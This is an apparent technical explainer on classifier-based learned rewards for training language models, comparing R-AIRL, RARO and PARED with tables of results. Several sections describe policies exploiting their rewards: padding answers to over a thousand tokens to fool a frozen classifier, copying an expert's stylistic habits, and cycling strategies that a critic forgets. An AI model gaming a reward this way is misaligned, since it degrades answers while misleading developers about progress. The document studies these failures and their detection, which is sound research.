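Early stopping requires true outcomes, because the learned reward usually doesn't show when to stop. Choosing the best of many saved policies by their test results also overestimates the chosen policy's success rate. If ten policies all succeed half the time and each gets 50 test rollouts, the best of them will score about 61% on average. Testing the chosen policy on new rollouts removes this bias. Early stopping cannot help when an exploit grows from the start along with the successes, as it did with the drawers. In that case, the reward had to change, for example through re-rendered images.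 Refitting the classifier might also work there, because rollouts with the wrong drawer open would become negatives while examples with the right one open stayed positive.

Any change to the classifier can bring back an old exploit, because the network may stop recognizing a failure that the policy no longer produces. A simple safeguard is to save every confirmed false positive and rescore them all after each update. If an old exploit again scores higher than real successes, the engineer can return it to the negative examples before the policy rediscovers it.

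## Rewards learned from expert text in language models

A classifier reward can also train a language model. The demonstrations are expert answers to a set of questions, written by people or a stronger model, and the rollouts are answers to the same questions from the model being trained. A classifier learns to distinguish the two, and the reward comes from its score. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text version of behavioural cloning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert answers.

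Each token (a word or part of a word) can count as one action, or the whole answer can count as a single action. In the second case, the answer gets one reward whatever its length, so the reward formula itself has no survival or termination bias. The classifier can still give higher rewards to long answers if the expert's answers are longer than the model's.

### What gives the expert's text away

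Every writer has habits, such as stock phrases, headings and a typical answer length. A classifier can learn these more easily than it can learn whether an argument is right, which may require solving the problem. It can therefore tell texts apart by who wrote them, just as a classifier could tell the robot images apart by the positions of the blocks.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) includes a control that gives an idea of the size of this effect. The classifiers first compared expert answers from GPT-5.1, which was told to write for a particular audience, with answers from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. They separated the two with an AUROC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and one with a neutral prompt, AUROC fell to 0.676, a loss of more than half the margin above chance. Some of that loss may reflect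 real quality, since GPT-5.1 probably also gives better answers than the smaller model. But these classifiers used only eight summary features, and a classifier that reads the full text has many more clues about which model wrote it.

Unlike the block positions, a writing habit is also something that the policy can copy to raise its reward.

### R-AIRL: the same styles on both sides

R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the labels so that the writer no longer determines the class. It compares the final answer of each model solution with the expert's final answer to the same question, and it adds deliberately damaged expert solutions:

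| | Expert's style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Original expert solutions | Solutions that reach the expert's answer |
| Negative examples | Corrupted expert solutions | Solutions that reach a different answer |

Both styles now appear in both classes, so recognising the writer helps the classifier much less. The balance is approximate because the share of model solutions that agree with the expert changes during training.

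For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions, a program corrupts solutions by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the two multiple-choice datasets, ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible explanation for each wrong option. These explanations may give the classifier a new shortcut if ChatGPT-5.2 writes differently from the original expert.

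An experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K separates the effects of the two changes. AUROC here measures whether right answers score above wrong ones:

| Labels used to train the classifier | Policy's correct answers | AUROC | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or model | 31% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Agreement, plus corrupted solutions | 56% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

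Relabelling accounts for the whole improvement in the policy. Adding the corruptions made the classifier better at ranking answers and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but it did not improve the policy further. The first classifier had the lowest calibration error of the three, 8% compared with 22% and 31%, yet the policy trained against it was by far the worst.

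On GSM8K, the expert's final answer is normally correct, so checking agreement with it is effectively the same as checking an answer key, although the paper describes this as weak supervision that needs no external checker. The result of that check could be used directly as the reward, and training on correct outcomes did better than R-AIRL for all three models on all three datasets. R-AIRL is good evidence that better labels reduce style shortcuts, but it doesn't show how to get such labels for an essay, which has no final answer to compare.

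### Sparse and dense rewards

R-AIRL's classifier can score the last token only (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each policy answered correctly:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
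| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| True outcome | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

The sparse reward clearly beat SFT here, by about 14 to 16 points. On the medical and general-knowledge questions, it beat SFT for two of the three models, but by at most 1.7 points, which could be chance. The third model, Llama, did better with SFT on both datasets.

The paper attributes the trouble with dense rewards to classification errors at individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. The way R-AIRL combines the scores probably matters too. It averages log D − log(1 − D) over the answer and gives every token the same advantage, so even the dense reward does not show which step was wrong. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 score 1 and the 5 tokens of a wrong step score −3. It averages 0.80, while an answer with no mistake averages 1.00. If a more expert-like style adds 0.3 to every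 token of the wrong answer, its average rises to 1.10, higher than the correct answer's. With a single score at the end, the classifier has at least processed the whole solution before scoring it.

Dense scores may be more useful for finding mistakes. In a test with one inserted error per solution, the largest drop in Llama's dense score was within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. The inserted errors were changed signs and numbers, much like the corruptions in the classifier's training data, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

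### Signs of exploitation in R-AIRL

The researchers detect exploitation by comparing the learned reward and the classifier's accuracy with the share of correct answers on separate questions. They count classifier accuracy near 50% as progress only if the share of correct answers also increases, since such accuracy can mean that the classifier has stopped working. They report that denser rewards more often fail to match performance on the task, and list this as a limitation of the method.

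The dense policy's 38.4% accuracy on GSM8K does not by itself prove exploitation, since a very noisy reward can also ruin a policy. The classifier's AUROC did not reveal the failure, as it was 0.71 with the dense reward and 0.70 with the sparse one, probably each measured on its own policy's answers. Calibration error did differ, at 45% for the dense reward and 8% for the sparse one. Although the dense reward was harmful, or at least useless, for training, it was still useful for selecting answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the failed policy raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%.

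R-AIRL has three safeguards against a classifier that lags behind the policy. It trains the classifier on examples from the 50 most recent batches, updates it three times for every policy update, and limits how large a token's reward can get. The limit seems to matter least. In a test of six settings, policies answered 52% to 58% of questions correctly, and the policy trained with no limit scored 58%.

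The researchers also saved the version of each policy that answered the most validation questions correctly. This early stopping protects the final results from a late collapse, so they don't show how the policy would have ended up if nobody could check its answers.

### RARO: comparing two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) labels answers by their source but has the classifier compare them in pairs. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), gives a language model critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic reasons in writing, then either identifies one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. It receives the answers without the policy's reasoning, which removes some clues about who wrote each one.

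The rewards below use the tie values that worked best in a small test on maths problems:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the critic can identify the expert's answer with probability p, choosing between the two answers earns it an average reward of p, so it does better to declare a tie unless p is above 0.55. When the answers are equally good, the critic declares a tie and the policy earns 0.6. If the critic had to guess instead, the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random, which would push it in arbitrary directions. A classifier that scores one answer at a time also has to guess once the policy matches the expert, and Cai and colleagues found that training with one was unstable.

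The policy also exploited the critic by cycling through a fixed set of strategies for fooling it. The critic tended to forget old strategies as it learned about new ones, so RARO stores all past answers and takes half of the critic's training pairs from this store. It also uses the same language model as both policy and critic, which saves memory and may let each role benefit from what the other learns.

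Removing one component at a time from a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these results on DeepMath, a collection of maths problems:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic scores one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason in writing | 35.9% |
| No stored answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the first two drops could be due to chance. Without stored answers, RARO did no better than SFT, which scored 35.7%.

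A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% for training on true outcomes. On Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, a smaller model scored 54.4% with RARO, 40.7% with SFT and 57.7% with training on true outcomes. A program checked these answers independently of the critic, so the gains cannot come from exploiting the critic.

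### PARED: a classifier with eight named features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), the method of Wiliński and colleagues, restricts what the classifier can use. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model, Gemma 3 27B
- the shares of five topics, estimated from the words in the answer
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

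The classifier is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. Each of these 44 terms has a weight that anyone can read. The reward for an answer is log D.

The researchers used 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, and trained a separate classifier for each audience. On held-out answers, the classifiers separated GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B well. They were much less useful for choosing among 16 answers that GPT-OSS-20B had written to the same prompt. Another language model compared the highest-scoring answer with one of the others picked at random:

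| Audience | AUROC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% |
| Children | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% |

The 95% interval for adults runs from 48.8% to 59.3%, so the classifier may not have helped with that group at all. Wiliński and colleagues point out that telling two writers apart is a different problem from ranking one writer's answers, and suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. Their control with GPT-5.1 on both sides fits the first explanation, because a feature that mainly identifies the writer is of little use when one writer produced all the answers.

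### How a policy exploited length

The length study in the same paper shows how a frozen classifier of this kind can fail. The researchers took Qwen2.5-3B after SFT on the demonstrations and trained it once with a frozen classifier and once with a classifier they kept refitting. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to recent answers with matching demonstrations. Both runs used the same features and a KL penalty.

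The frozen classifier's weights showed the risk before training. The weights on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and those on length squared were +2.75 and +0.88. Because the classifier also used products of length and other features, length counted for more in harmless answers and for less in helpful ones. Padding therefore raised the reward most in answers that were harmless but unhelpful, such as long refusals.

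If an answer for adults scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.8 to the log-odds. This rough estimate ignores the topics. The increase would raise D from 0.50 to 0.94 without any change in quality.

The policy did lengthen its answers by that much:

| | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
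| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Distance from expert lengths, adults | 948 tokens | 174 tokens |
| Distance from expert lengths, children | 987 tokens | 133 tokens |
| Final AUROC, adults | 0.094 | 0.546 |
| Final AUROC, children | 0.057 | 0.533 |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The distance between two length distributions is the average change in length needed to turn one into the other. An AUROC near zero means that the frozen classifier scored almost every policy answer as more expert-like than the expert's own.

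Quality fell as well. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, before any of this training, and adds versions of PARED without the length feature:

| Starting policy | Length feature | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Included | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| After SFT | Included | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | Left out | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After SFT | Left out | 83.7% | 84.6% |

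SFT alone won 79.0%, so further training on the frozen classifier made the SFT policy worse, while training with refitting improved it. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with refitting won 84.2% of decided cases against the one trained with the frozen classifier. When training started from the original model instead, the frozen classifier did not lengthen outputs to a comparable degree, and the direct comparison was inconclusive.

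Freezing made little difference without the length feature. The researchers evaluated those versions in a separate batch, so comparisons between the upper and lower halves of the table are less reliable. Still, from the original model the gap is more than 12 points, which suggests leaving out an exploitable feature can be a simpler remedy than refitting.

Together, the weights, the change in length and the reversed AUROC are strong evidence that the frozen reward caused the long answers. How often this would happen is less clear, since the study reports only one training run per condition. Refitting the reward reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as answers still grew by about 95 tokens and ended up longer than the expert's.

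### What readable features can and cannot do

If the features are named, an engineer can look for a suspicious weight before training and then check whether the policy is moving in the direction it rewards. A suspicious weight isn't proof of a problem, because the policy may never exploit it. A drop in AUROC below 0.5 is a useful second warning, and checking for it requires only held-out demonstrations, not labelled outcomes. The drop can be a false alarm if the policy has become more helpful than the expert and the classifier rewards helpfulness, so the engineer still has to find out which feature changed.

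An error inside a feature is harder to detect. If the policy learned phrases that Gemma overrates as helpful, the helpfulness score would rise and the classifier's weights would still look reasonable. This may have happened in one of the paper's comparisons, where Qwen's win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8% when it was trained after SFT directly on the average of the two Gemma scores. However, the same reward worked better than PARED when the policy was Gemma 3 4B, with win rates of 75.9% and 61.8% respectively.

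The classifier also can't respond to anything the features omit. Two answers with the same eight numbers earn the same reward, even if one contains a false claim that Gemma missed.

An AUROC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the policy matches the expert on the features the classifier uses, because the logistic regression can detect differences only in their averages, squares and pairwise products. During the refitted run after SFT, AUROC stayed close to 0.5 while a broader measure of the distance between the two sets of features tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

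Hiding the full text from the classifier may still make training more stable. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, a 2026 method by Damani and colleagues that combines a discriminator with an independent check of the answer. When the discriminator received complete stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable. Training was more stable when the discriminator received summarised features instead.

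### When a language model judges the result

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge for all of PARED's win rates. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties and excluded them. This reduces bias from answer order but not bias toward a certain style. The judge's instructions also emphasise safety and helpfulness, which two of the classifier's features measure, so a shared error in assessing them could inflate both the reward and the win rate. Wiliński and colleagues used different model families for the expert, the features and the judge to limit this risk, but they acknowledge that style and length may still explain part of the gains. A simple bias toward long answers cannot explain the results of the length study, where the longer answers lost.

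The RARO experiments also include poetry, which no program can check. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model trained with SFT. During training, the policy's reward, the critic's reward and the validation score all oscillated, though the validation score rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillation reflects harmful instability or several equally good styles of poetry. GPT-5's judgments alone are not enough to tell, but human readers could compare poems from the peaks and troughs without knowing which were which.
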